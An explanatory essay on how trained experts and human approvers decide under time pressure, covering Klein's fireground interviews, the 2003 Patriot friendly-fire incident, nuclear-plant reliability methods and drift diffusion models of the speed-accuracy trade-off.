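# How fast trained experts can decide, and what hurried approval costs

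## What it means to decide or approve under time pressure

Psychologists, economists, doctors and military researchers study how people decide under time pressure, when they have seconds or minutes instead of hours, and how often they get it wrong. Some of the people they study, such as firefighters and emergency doctors, work out for themselves what to do. Others are approvers, who accept or refuse an action that a colleague or a machine has proposed.

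*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the rear. The water did little. He backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The seat of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". The researchers guess that the combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water did not match an ordinary house fire, and that he reacted to the mismatch.

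In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army crew was operating a Patriot battery, a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. A symbol on their radar display indicated an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software had classified the track from its flight profile and lack of a friendly identification signal. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both crew members of a British Tornado jet returning to base. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed if the Patriot crew had waited.

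The fire officer had to come up with the evacuation himself. The Patriot crew was shown a classification and had to answer yes or no, and their mistake was answering yes quickly.

### From event to action

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating how often plant operators fail divides a person's response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, with a further category for coordination between teams. The fire officer noticed the heat and the quiet, never understood them, decided to leave anyway, and gave the order. At the Patriot battery, the software handled detection and much of the understanding, and the crew mainly had to decide.

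The Commission's method also separates getting something wrong despite having enough time from running out of time. Call the probability of an error with adequate time P_c, and the probability that the response needs more time than there is P_t. The overall probability of failure is then

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

With a 5% chance of error (P_c) and a 10% chance of running out of time (P_t), the operator fails 14.5% of the time. An actual shortage of time raises P_t, and a feeling of urgency can raise P_c. The Commission notes that this feeling may not reflect the real situation, so an operator who wrongly believes that time is short can make more errors even when there is plenty of time left.

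Most studies time only part of the sequence from noticing a problem to acting on it. In the laboratory, the clock typically runs until the participant commits to an answer, as Spiliopoulos and Ortmann explain in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (2017). The problem is already on the screen and the action is usually a key press, so noticing and acting take little time. Klein and colleagues asked fire commanders to estimate from memory how long each decision had taken, and coded answers like "immediately" as under a minute. In *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (2019), Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues limited the time clinicians spent searching the medical literature, then moved them to a separate screen to finish. A "one-minute decision" can therefore mean quite different things, and when someone approves a machine's proposal, the figure often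 leaves out everything the machine did beforehand.

### Deadlines and felt pressure

Van der Vegt and colleagues distinguish time constraints from time pressure, following Ordóñez and Benson. Any task with a deadline has a time constraint, but a person is under time pressure only if the deadline causes enough stress that they feel a need to cope with it.

A deadline doesn't always create time pressure. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes a study that set limits of three, six and nine minutes per question. Clinicians in earlier work had needed 6.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the team intended these limits to create pressure on 84%, 50% and 16% of questions respectively. Most questions under the nine-minute limit should therefore have involved no pressure, even though every one had a deadline. These percentages are predictions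 based on earlier answering times and don't measure how hurried anyone felt.

People can also feel hurried because someone has told them they will probably run out of time. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, researchers used a card game in which players learn by trial and error which decks lose money. They told some players that the time allowed was usually too short to finish, and others that it was usually enough. The players who were told it was too short did significantly worse.

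How strong the feeling of time pressure gets is less settled. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, compares three models of it, based on a ratio, a difference and a relative difference. For example, someone who needs two minutes and gets one is a minute short, and so is someone who needs an hour and gets 59 minutes. The difference model implies that they feel equally pressed, which seems hard to believe, while the ratio model implies that the first person feels much more pressed.

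Time pressure can also exist without a deadline. *Reevaluating the concept of time pressure* points out that research has concentrated on fixed limits and neglected the pressure that comes from opportunities lost by waiting. Nobody sets a fire commander a time limit, but the fire keeps growing, so Klein and colleagues rated time pressure by danger, on a four-point scale from a stable incident to threatened loss of life. Because "high time pressure" means a threat to life in their study and three minutes on a timer in the clinical study, comparisons between the two need some care.

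Spiliopoulos and Ortmann summarise fairly consistent findings on how people adapt to time pressure. Hurried people take in less information, and take it in faster. They also compare options on a few selected features instead of weighing each option as a whole. An approver usually has only one option to consider, so a hurried approver may check it less.

### Self-chosen and imposed speed

Suppose two mechanics each name a fault in five seconds. The first recognises the rattle of a loose heat shield, having heard it hundreds of times. The second has a line of cars waiting and a manager who allows five seconds per car. The first mechanic chose the speed, and was fast because the answer came quickly, while the second had the speed imposed. Economists call the first kind of response time endogenous and the second exogenous. Klein and colleagues make the same distinction when they remark that a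 commander may decide rapidly simply "because it can be" done rapidly. Both can apply at once, as when an expert sees the answer immediately and would have had no time to look for another.

Deciding quickly because a case is easy is different from deciding quickly because time is short, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. Imagine a doctor who settles 80 easy cases in ten seconds each, with 2% errors, and 20 hard cases in two minutes each, with 20% errors. These figures don't show that the doctor should speed up, even though the fast decisions had a tenth of the error rate, because the fast cases were the easy ones and the doctor never decided a hard case in ten seconds. To measure the effect of hurrying, someone has to give the same person less time on the same kind of case and count the extra errors. Researchers call that rise in errors the speed-accuracy trade-off.

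Queues create time pressure less visibly than deadlines do. An approver with thirty requests to clear before lunch has no time limit on any single one. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues that set a time limit for a whole set of tasks, and people spent more time on the harder ones. An approver can do this only if difficult requests look difficult at a glance, and a dangerous request may look routine.

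### Who counts as an expert

Researchers pick out experts by years of practice, by rank or the opinion of colleagues, or by measured performance. These often disagree.

The fire study used years of service and rank to identify experts. Its 26 officers averaged 23 years of service, none had fewer than 12, and some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could speak to. But Klein and colleagues write that the local firefighters at one incident, an oil pumping station fire that took about a week to contain, "could not be considered experts". Long service had made them good at the fires they usually fought, but they had never faced one like this.

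Years of experience are a weak measure of expertise if people never find out how their decisions turned out. Colleagues' opinions partly reflect skill, but also confidence, seniority and a few memorable successes. Measured performance is the best of the three where it exists, as it does for chess players, whose ratings come from their results, but it only covers the skills tested. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but the Ministry of Defence found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats, and not on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Similarly, an approver who is good at a job isn't necessarily good at spotting a bad proposal about it.

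### How approving differs from deciding

An approver doesn't have to come up with an answer, but a real check still requires understanding the situation well enough to see what the proposer missed. Approving also differs from the task that made fast expert judgement well known. Klein and colleagues had a category for decisions in which a commander received options from outside and selected one, but they found no examples across 156 decision points. Their evidence therefore can't directly show how well the same commanders would approve someone else's plan.

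The effect of running out of time also depends on the system's default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions. An approver who runs out of time has in effect refused if the system needs a yes before it acts, but has approved if it acts unless someone objects. The same equipment can sometimes work either way. A report from the think tank CNAS (2017) describes the Patriot air defense system's semi-automatic mode as keeping the operator very much in the loop, and its automatic mode as quite different.

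Training and habit can also make people more likely to approve, even when the software waits for a human decision. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer on a Patriot crew decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires. The officer is formally free to refuse, but the Ministry of Defence says Patriot crews learn to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

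An approver can err by accepting a proposal that should have been refused (wrongful approval) or by refusing one that should have been accepted (wrongful refusal). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes both errors among people who supervise automated systems. Some rely on the system too much and miss its errors, a tendency known as automation bias. Others trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs.

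A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error an approver is making. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad. An approver who says yes to everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the bad proposals. A careful approver who catches eight of the ten but wrongly refuses 30 good proposals is right only 96.8% of the time. If a wrongful approval does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the careful approver causes 130 units of harm and the one who always says yes causes 500.

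The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let p be the probability that the proposal is bad, A the loss from a wrongful approval and R the loss from a wrongful refusal. Refusing is better when p is greater than R / (A + R), which in this example is about 2%. Before any checking, p is 1%, so an approver with no time to check should approve every proposal, including all the bad ones. Checking is worth the time because it can raise p above 2%.

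Real records often show only one of the errors. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the combat phase of the 2003 war. That is an alarming rate of wrongful approval, though it is based on only two incidents. It also counts only engagements, so it doesn't measure how often crews held fire when they should have shot.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Without this understanding and control, they warn, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Someone with a minute to approve an action has plenty of time to press the button but may have far too little to understand what it will do.

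### Time ranges and kinds of evidence

It helps to sort fast decisions into four rough ranges:

- **Under a second.** A person can notice something and release a prepared response, as in returning a fast serve. Nobody can read a proposal in this time.
- **Seconds, up to about ten.** This is enough to recognise a familiar situation. At four words a second, a forty-word request uses up all ten seconds on reading alone.
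- **Up to a minute.** The Patriot crew's decision falls here, and so do most of the fire commanders' by their own estimates. There may be time for one or two checks if the information is at hand.
- **Several minutes.** A person can look something up or ask a colleague, as in the clinical search study.

The evidence comes from quite different kinds of study. In laboratory experiments, researchers can impose time pressure and count errors, but the tasks are often much simpler than real work. Interviews can show what experienced people noticed in real emergencies, but they depend on memory and rarely establish whether the decision was right. Researchers can score each move in chess, though both players see the whole board. Simulators let researchers repeat a realistic emergency without the danger. Accident inquiries cover decisions with real stakes and provide detailed timelines, but they mostly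 examine cases that went wrong, so they can't give an error rate. Experiments on approval can measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, because the researchers know which proposals are bad, but participants seldom have to live with the consequences.

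## Models and laboratory tests of speed against accuracy

The clearest measurements of how much accuracy people lose by hurrying come from laboratory tasks that take a second or so, such as judging whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. The same person can repeat such a task hundreds of times at different speeds. Researchers mostly explain the results with evidence accumulation models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to choose.

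### How the evidence accumulation model works

Suppose the dots are drifting to the right, with a lot of random movement mixed in. The viewer keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Evidence for "right" raises the total and evidence for "left" lowers it. The viewer answers "right" if the total reaches an upper threshold, +a, and "left" if it falls to a lower threshold, −a. On average, the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, known as the drift. Noise of size s makes the total fluctuate, so it sometimes reaches the wrong threshold first.

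The best-known version is the drift diffusion model. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) splits reaction time into the time spent deciding and the time spent perceiving the stimulus and moving a finger or an eye. Perceiving and moving together typically take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, which lengthens only the decision time.

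Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for the error rate and the mean decision time:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a careful decision takes roughly a/v, the distance to the threshold divided by the average speed towards it. Here are four cases with s = 1 and time in arbitrary units:

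| Person | Drift v | Threshold a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful novice | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Hurried novice | 1 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| Hurried expert | 2 | 0.5 | 11.9% | 0.19 |
| Careful expert | 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

A novice who halves the threshold decides in less than a third of the time but makes more than twice as many errors. The expert takes in evidence twice as fast, so with the same low threshold they match the careful novice's error rate of 11.9% in a quarter of the time. The same expert would make only 1.8% errors by taking two and a half times as long. Comparing the hurried expert with a novice doesn't show how much accuracy the expert loses by hurrying.

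In this model, greater skill means a higher drift. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* uses the same formulas and treats learning as amplifying the incoming signal. This helps until the noise in the signal itself becomes the limit, because practice can't remove that noise. A veteran radar operator looking at an ambiguous track may soon reach a point where only more data would help.

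Bogacz and colleagues explain that when evidence arrives at a steady rate, accumulating it to a fixed threshold is the fastest way to reach a given error rate in a two-way choice. Even someone who did this perfectly would make more errors when hurried, so a better strategy would not remove the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### Hurrying people in the laboratory

Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces this research on choices back to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that accuracy varied with the time they took. Henmon's participants chose their own speed, so later researchers began to control it. Some told people to favour speed or accuracy. Fitts deducted 0.1 points for a fast wrong answer when speed mattered and 0.5 when accuracy did. Others set deadlines, or signalled at an unpredictable moment that people had to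 answer immediately.

The fastest answers are typically no better than guesses, but accuracy climbs steeply as people take more time, then levels off. Heitz and Engle, for example, asked people with high and low working memory capacity to identify the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. The two groups were about equally accurate at the fastest speeds and again when they had enough time, but the high-capacity group improved faster in between. A test at a single speed could therefore have shown a clear difference between the groups or none, depending on the speed chosen.

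Some errors under a deadline are plain guesses. Ollman suggested that a hurried person either guesses or decides properly, and that more hurry only leads to more guesses. Yellott found support for this with an easy colour task. But when Swensson used a harder task, comparing the lengths of rectangles, and excluded the likely guesses, accuracy still varied with time. Reed got a similar result by letting people answer only on a signal, which ruled out quick guesses. So a hurried approver might approve some requests without reading them and read the rest less thoroughly.

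*Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* (Teichert, Ferrera and Grinband, 2014) gives a good example of how large the effect can be. Thirteen people, one of them an author, watched two overlapping streams of moving dots, one lighter than the background and one darker. A cue told them which stream to follow, and they pressed a left or right key to report its direction. The other stream, meant to distract them, stood out more and moved the same way, the opposite way or upwards. Each person was told to be as fast as possible in 324 trials and as accurate as possible in another 324, with no deadline in either condition.

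Participants got 98% right in an average of 593 milliseconds when they aimed for accuracy, and 90% right in 498 milliseconds when they aimed for speed. Aiming for speed saved about a sixth of the time but led to five times as many errors.

Reaction times fell by only a sixth, but much of each was spent seeing the dots and pressing the key. If the simple formulas above held exactly here, deciding would have taken about 180 milliseconds in the accurate condition and 85 in the fast one, a cut of more than half. These estimates are rough because the formulas assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate, whereas in this task the early evidence comes largely from the distracting dots, since attention takes time to settle on the right stream.

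Teichert and colleagues measured that delay in a second experiment, in which seven people saw the dots for 17 to 500 milliseconds and had to answer in time with a click. From these measurements, they worked out that people who aimed for accuracy raised their thresholds and also waited slightly longer before they started to count the evidence. An approver whose eye goes first to the most prominent line of a request might benefit from a similar pause, although an experiment with moving dots is fairly weak evidence for that.

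People also differ in how careful they are. Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, showed 84 people a brief flash of 40 dots and asked whether red or blue was more common. They took 2.27 seconds on average and got 67.4% right, and the slower participants were more accurate. When the researchers fitted the model to each person, they found that speed depended mainly on the threshold and hardly at all on the drift. Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of skill, since the fast participants were mostly less careful and no better at judging the colours.

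The same people then worked in pairs and could see each other's answers as they came in. The less careful member tended to answer first, and the pair's accuracy depended on that person's threshold, while the more careful partner's threshold had no clear effect. The pairs did about as well as the same people alone, partly because the less careful members took more care. The less careful member's influence could matter where two people must both approve an action, because the second may see the first one's quick approval.

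### Minimum reaction times and Hick's law

Lowering the threshold can't bring a reaction time below the time needed to perceive and move, which is 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for simple displays and practised movements. Someone who answers in only that time is guessing.

The number of possible responses matters too. William Hick, a British psychologist, found in 1952 that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives. A common form of Hick's law is

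T = b log₂(n + 1)

where n is the number of alternatives and b is a constant for the person and the task. Choosing among eight keys then takes twice as long as choosing between two, even though there are four times as many keys.

Hick's law applies to tasks such as pressing the key that matches a light, where the right response is obvious as soon as the light comes on. An approver has only two responses, so picking one is very quick. The approver spends nearly all of the time working out whether the proposal is sound, which Hick's law doesn't cover.

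### Deadlines and falling thresholds

The formulas above assume that the threshold stays constant during a decision, which can be wasteful when there is a deadline. Someone who is still undecided a moment before time runs out gains nothing by waiting for strong evidence, and would do better to pick whichever option is slightly ahead. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, note that with a fixed deadline the best threshold falls over time, even if each extra second of waiting carries the same penalty.

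In the model, the chance of an error depends on the threshold at the moment of choice. With v = 1 and s = 1, a choice is wrong 11.9% of the time at a threshold of 1, and 38% of the time if the threshold has fallen to 0.25. Answers given just before a deadline may therefore rest on very little evidence.

It's hard to check whether people lower their thresholds during a decision, because the running total of evidence is normally inside their heads. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) put the total on the screen, as a pigeon wandering towards one of two piles of seeds. Participants chose a pile whenever they liked, and the pigeon's position at that moment revealed their threshold. Among 60 people, the threshold fell only slightly as a decision went on. However, each block of trials had a total budget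 of 600 pigeon steps and no limit on any single decision. A slow decision left fewer steps for later ones but had no deadline of its own, and people with a real deadline might lower their thresholds more.

In the same experiment, participants raised their thresholds when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from nothing to four coins. Those who were hasty relative to others in one block tended to be so in the next. Participants also used higher thresholds in blocks where the evidence was predictably weaker, but when strong and weak evidence came in random order, they used about the same threshold for both. An approver whose queue mixes routine and tricky requests may likewise demand no more evidence for the tricky ones.

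### Why fast choices can be the more accurate ones

In many laboratory tasks, fast answers tend to be better than slow ones, which is odd if less time means more errors. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) reports the same pattern in professional chess.

Fudenberg and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between decisions stopped by the experimenter and those people stop themselves. If an experimenter interrupts people at a set time, accuracy rises with time, because people start out guessing and then gather evidence. If people choose when to stop, they stop early when the evidence happens to be clear and continue when it isn't, so their slow decisions are the ones where the evidence was poor.

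In their version of the model, the person doesn't know in advance how different the two options are, and incurs a constant penalty for each moment of looking. A running total near zero means little at the start, but after a long time it suggests that the options are nearly equal, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm and more looking isn't worthwhile. The best threshold therefore shrinks towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent so far. Late choices rest on weaker evidence and are more often wrong.

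They also prove that, for cases of the same difficulty, fast choices are more accurate if the threshold falls over time, and slow choices are more accurate if it rises. If the threshold is constant, accuracy does not depend on the time taken.

Even with a constant threshold, a mix of easy and hard cases can make fast decisions look more accurate than slow ones, as with the doctor's cases earlier. In the model, a person with a threshold of 1 takes 0.48 time units on easy cases, which have a drift of 2, and gets 1.8% of them wrong. Hard cases, with a drift of 0.5, take 0.92 time units, and the person gets 26.9% wrong. Hurrying the person by halving the threshold raises the error rate to 11.9% on the easy cases and 37.8% on the hard ones.

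Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Swensson and by Luce in which, on the same kind of task, fast answers were more accurate under normal conditions but slow answers were more accurate once people had an incentive to be quick.

Their result also depends on people having the right expectations about the problem. In their example, people should look longer at two apartments than at two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same, because apartments vary more. Someone who expects apartments to vary as little as lunches will stop too early, and a quick, confident choice then isn't a good sign.

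### Approving when most proposals are sound

An approver rarely starts with an open mind. If most earlier proposals were fine, it's reasonable to lean towards yes, and in the model this means that the running total starts closer to the yes threshold. Bogacz and colleagues, following Edwards, give the best starting point as

starting point = (s²/2v) ln(odds)

where the odds are those that the proposal is sound, such as 4 to 1 if 80% are. The shift is larger when the evidence is harder to read. In three earlier experiments, participants' estimated starting points were closer to this formula than to a rival formula with half the shift.

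Suppose an approver has v = 1, a = 1 and s = 1, and 80% of proposals are sound. The total starts at 0.69 and has to rise only another 0.31 to reach yes. The average decision time drops from 0.76 to 0.35, and the overall error rate stays at 11.9%. However, the approver now refuses only 1.6% of the sound proposals and approves 53% of the bad ones, compared with 11.9% for each before.

Once more than 88% of proposals are sound, the starting point reaches the threshold and the approver says yes without looking. Always saying yes is then wrong less often than looking, which gives the wrong answer 11.9% of the time. For a hurried approver with a threshold of 0.5, the cutoff is 73%, so time pressure can end checking while more than a quarter of proposals are still bad. A careful expert, with v = 2 and a = 1, would keep looking until 98% were sound.

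Whether a proposal is worth examining also depends on the pace of work. Bogacz and colleagues derive the decision thresholds that give the most correct answers per unit of time. With v = 1, s = 1 and a delay of five time units between finishing one decision and starting the next, their formula implies that looking stops being worthwhile once about 88% of proposals are sound. With a delay of only one time unit, it stops being worthwhile at about 67%, because each moment of looking takes up a larger share of the working time. So if all errors are equally serious, blind approval becomes worthwhile at a lower percentage of sound proposals when the queue moves faster.

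Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals often do unequal amounts of harm. If wrongful approvals do more, the starting point should move back towards no, and the simplest correction is to divide the odds that a proposal is good by the ratio of the two harms. In the earlier example of 10 bad proposals in 1,000, the odds were 99 to 1, which puts the starting point at 2.3, far beyond the yes threshold of 1. But a wrongful approval in that example did 50 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Dividing the odds by 50 leaves about 2 to 1 and a starting point of 0.34, which is below the threshold, so the approver should examine the proposal before deciding.

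This correction may be too strong in slow-paced work. In simulations with equally likely options and unequal rewards, Bogacz and colleagues found that the best shift was only half as large when delays between decisions were long.

The calculations also assume that approvers know how informative the evidence is. If an approver believes the drift is 2 when it is 1, a threshold of 0.5 would give 26.9% errors instead of the 11.9% they expect. Without feedback on past approvals, they would be unlikely to notice the difference.

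Rewards may influence decisions most when time is shortest. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that very fast answers strongly favoured the option with the higher reward, and that this bias shrank to a steady level as people had more time with the stimulus. All four participants who responded to rewards showed this pattern. This is a small sample, but if the same holds for approvers, an employer who praises quick approvals would distort the most hurried decisions most.

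### The chance of not finishing in time

In the basic model, everyone eventually reaches an answer, so the model leaves out P_t, the chance that time runs out first. Nuclear safety analysts plot that chance against the time available and call the graph a time-reliability curve.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a well-known curve in their 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear power plants. They estimated that a control-room crew has a 10% chance of still not having diagnosed an abnormal event after ten minutes, a 1% chance after twenty and a 0.1% chance after thirty. These figures came largely from expert judgement.

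The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current method is more specific to the task. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe the full method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. To judge whether there is enough time, the analyst estimates a range of likely times for the task and a range for the time available, then calculates how often the task would take longer than the time available. In one of the commission's examples, set in a confined space, the time available is fixed at 60 seconds and only the time required varies.

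Suppose an approver needs a median of 40 seconds to check a proposal properly, and that the times follow a lognormal distribution with a log spread of 0.5. About two-thirds of the checks then take between 24 and 66 seconds, and a few take much longer. The chance of overrunning is

P_t = 1 − Φ(ln(T/40) / 0.5)

where T is the time available in seconds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 92% at 20 seconds, 21% at 60 seconds and 1.4% at 120 seconds.

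The average check in this example takes about 45 seconds, but if a manager allowed a minute for each, a fifth would still overrun. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that analysts typically reduce walkthroughs, training records and interviews to a single figure for the time required, which can hide the risk created by differences between crews and plant conditions.

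If the time available is also uncertain, with a median of 120 seconds and the same log spread of 0.5, the chance of overrunning rises from 1.4% to about 6%.

Working faster reduces the risk of running out of time but increases the risk of a mistake, so whether it helps depends on how much time is available. Suppose a careful check has a median time of 40 seconds and a 5% error rate, while a quick check has a median of 20 seconds and a 15% error rate, and the logarithms of their times have the same spread. If a check fails when it is wrong or runs out of time, the quick check is better with 60 seconds available, failing 16% of the time compared with 25% for the careful one. With 120 seconds, the careful check is better, failing 6% of the time compared with 15% for the quick one.

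This calculation treats every overrun as a failure. If an overrun counts as approval, the harm depends on how many of the proposals are bad.

### How far the models extend to complex decisions

Researchers originally developed the drift diffusion model to describe trained people making rapid choices between two responses. It also applies to slower choices, since people took more than two seconds to judge the red and blue dots and many of the pigeon decisions took about as long. But these are still simple judgements, repeated many times and based on one kind of evidence.

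Sunde and colleagues acknowledge that most tests of the model have used simple choices, and argue that their chess results extend it to complex ones. The results fit the model, but they would also be expected if players recognised good moves at once and thought hard only when nothing came to mind. They therefore don't show that chess players add up evidence as the model describes.

Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that most natural decisions don't reward being correct as such, because an animal gets the value of whatever it chooses. If two options are equally good, it should take either one immediately, but in the standard model the decision maker waits for noise to push the total to a threshold. They make an exception for life-or-death choices, such as whether to flee from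 a possible predator, where a wrong answer is harmful and a slow one may be fatal. Deciding whether to approve a dangerous action seems closer to that kind of choice than to choosing between two good options.

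## Interviews and field observation of commanders

Fire commanders have to think of their own options, whereas people in laboratory tasks usually choose between options they are given. When Klein and colleagues began interviewing fire commanders in 1985, the commanders said they had usually considered only one option. The researchers had expected that commanders without time to weigh many options would compare just two, and had thought even that was a radical idea.

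The study helped start the field of naturalistic decision making, which looks at how experienced people decide on the job. Klein's *NDM: Implications for Design* (1993) describes the field's typical subject as decisions with high stakes, little time, vague or shifting goals and incomplete information. Researchers rely heavily on interviews, partly because emergencies are hard to observe in progress. Klein and colleagues rode along on a few fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby.

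### The fireground study

Seven of the ten fire departments the researchers approached agreed to take part. The 26 officers described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers asked for incidents that were unusual or hard to command, and most had happened within the past year. In an interview of about two hours, the officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back through it along a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each point, what else was possible, and what a less experienced officer might have got wrong.

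The researchers broke each story into decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have taken at least two courses of action. They found 156, or about five per incident. The officers rarely saw these moments as decisions. They usually couldn't think of any alternatives, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves.

At 127 of the decision points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type called for. At 18 (under 12%), the officer compared options, and at the other 11 the officer had to invent one. By the officers' own estimates, 122 of the 156 decisions (78%) took less than a minute. One fire, at an oil pumping station, went so differently that the researchers counted its decisions separately:

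| | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 22 | 134 |
| Recognised a familiar type | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Invented an option | 4 | 7 |
| Took under a minute | 6 | 116 |

The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular fires they remembered, but found only three examples. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. The researchers think that most officers had fought so many similar fires that the memories had merged into general types.

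Even the officers who compared options kept the comparison simple. One officer needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could send the firefighter up what was left of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer.

### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain these results. In this model, a commander who recognises a type of situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next, and what people typically do about it. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) describes three forms of the model, which differ in how much thinking the commander has to add to recognition.

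In the simplest form, the commander recognises the situation and does the typical thing. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. When Klein asked why he had taken the hoses inside at his last house fire, he explained that working from outside would only have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had taken account of the structure of the house and its distance from other buildings, but it hadn't occurred to him that he had a choice.

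When the situation is unclear, or something happens that doesn't fit, the commander has to diagnose it, either by checking which familiar type of situation has the same features or by building a story that would explain them. The officer in the opening example, who ordered his crew out of the burning house, got only partway through this. He told the interviewers, "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't." He didn't think of a fire in the basement, but he realised that his first diagnosis was wrong, and that was enough to make him leave.

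Another commander did find the explanation. He was dealing with a fire in the laundry chute of a four-storey apartment building and sent crews to fight it from above. Then he saw smoke coming from under the eaves at the front, and pictured the fire reaching the top floor and spreading along the hall. He stopped trying to put it out, called for more crews and started a search for residents.

In the third form, the commander checks an action by imagining it carried out, which Klein calls mental simulation. The head of a rescue squad found an unconscious driver trapped in a crashed car. Other firefighters were shouting for the standard tool, a hydraulic device that pries metal apart. He noticed that the roof supports had already snapped, so he imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out. He ran through this in his mind at least twice, found no problem and gave the order, which worked.

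If the commander does foresee a problem, they adjust the action, or drop it and try the next most typical one. They take the first option that seems good enough rather than looking for the best. They therefore always have an action ready, whereas someone comparing five plans has none until they finish.

Mental simulation can miss things, though. One commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. He rejected a rescue harness because it fastened at the front and she was lying face down. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, tried to think of another way to use it, and then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. He reached this decision in less than a minute. But those belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman was slender, so she slipped through and fell, fortunately into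 the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

### When experience runs out

The pumping station fire began in midwinter, when an oil tank ruptured and produced a wall of flames over 50 feet high. The site had no hydrants and very little foam, and the wind chill was −40°F. Fire companies from six small towns had to organise themselves on the spot, and the masks they wore against the cold made it hard to tell who was in charge. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, their heads "like stone" in one commander's words, and then took the third day off just to plan.

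They compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 at the other incidents. Nine of their decisions took more than five minutes, and no decision at any other incident took that long.

Klein and colleagues think the chiefs at the pumping station compared options mainly because they lacked experience, and what happened later supports this. Two specialists eventually arrived from a company that had dealt with such fires, and the local chiefs said the two men knew exactly what to do and where to get the equipment. But the chiefs also mostly decided in groups, and the researchers rated 86% of the decisions there in the lower half of their time pressure scale, compared with 31% elsewhere. The chiefs may have compared options because they lacked experience, were in a group, or had time.

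### How far to trust the interviews

Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decided and didn't score whether they decided well. They noticed some errors of judgement, and a tendency to go on fighting a fire after it was lost, but gave no error rate. In his 1995 talk, Klein described reviewing 25 decisions that had been labelled poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common reason. Some people had lacked timely information, and others had explained away one warning sign after another. Without a matching count of good decisions, the review can't show how much experience reduces errors. Chess gives better evidence on whether an expert's first idea is good.

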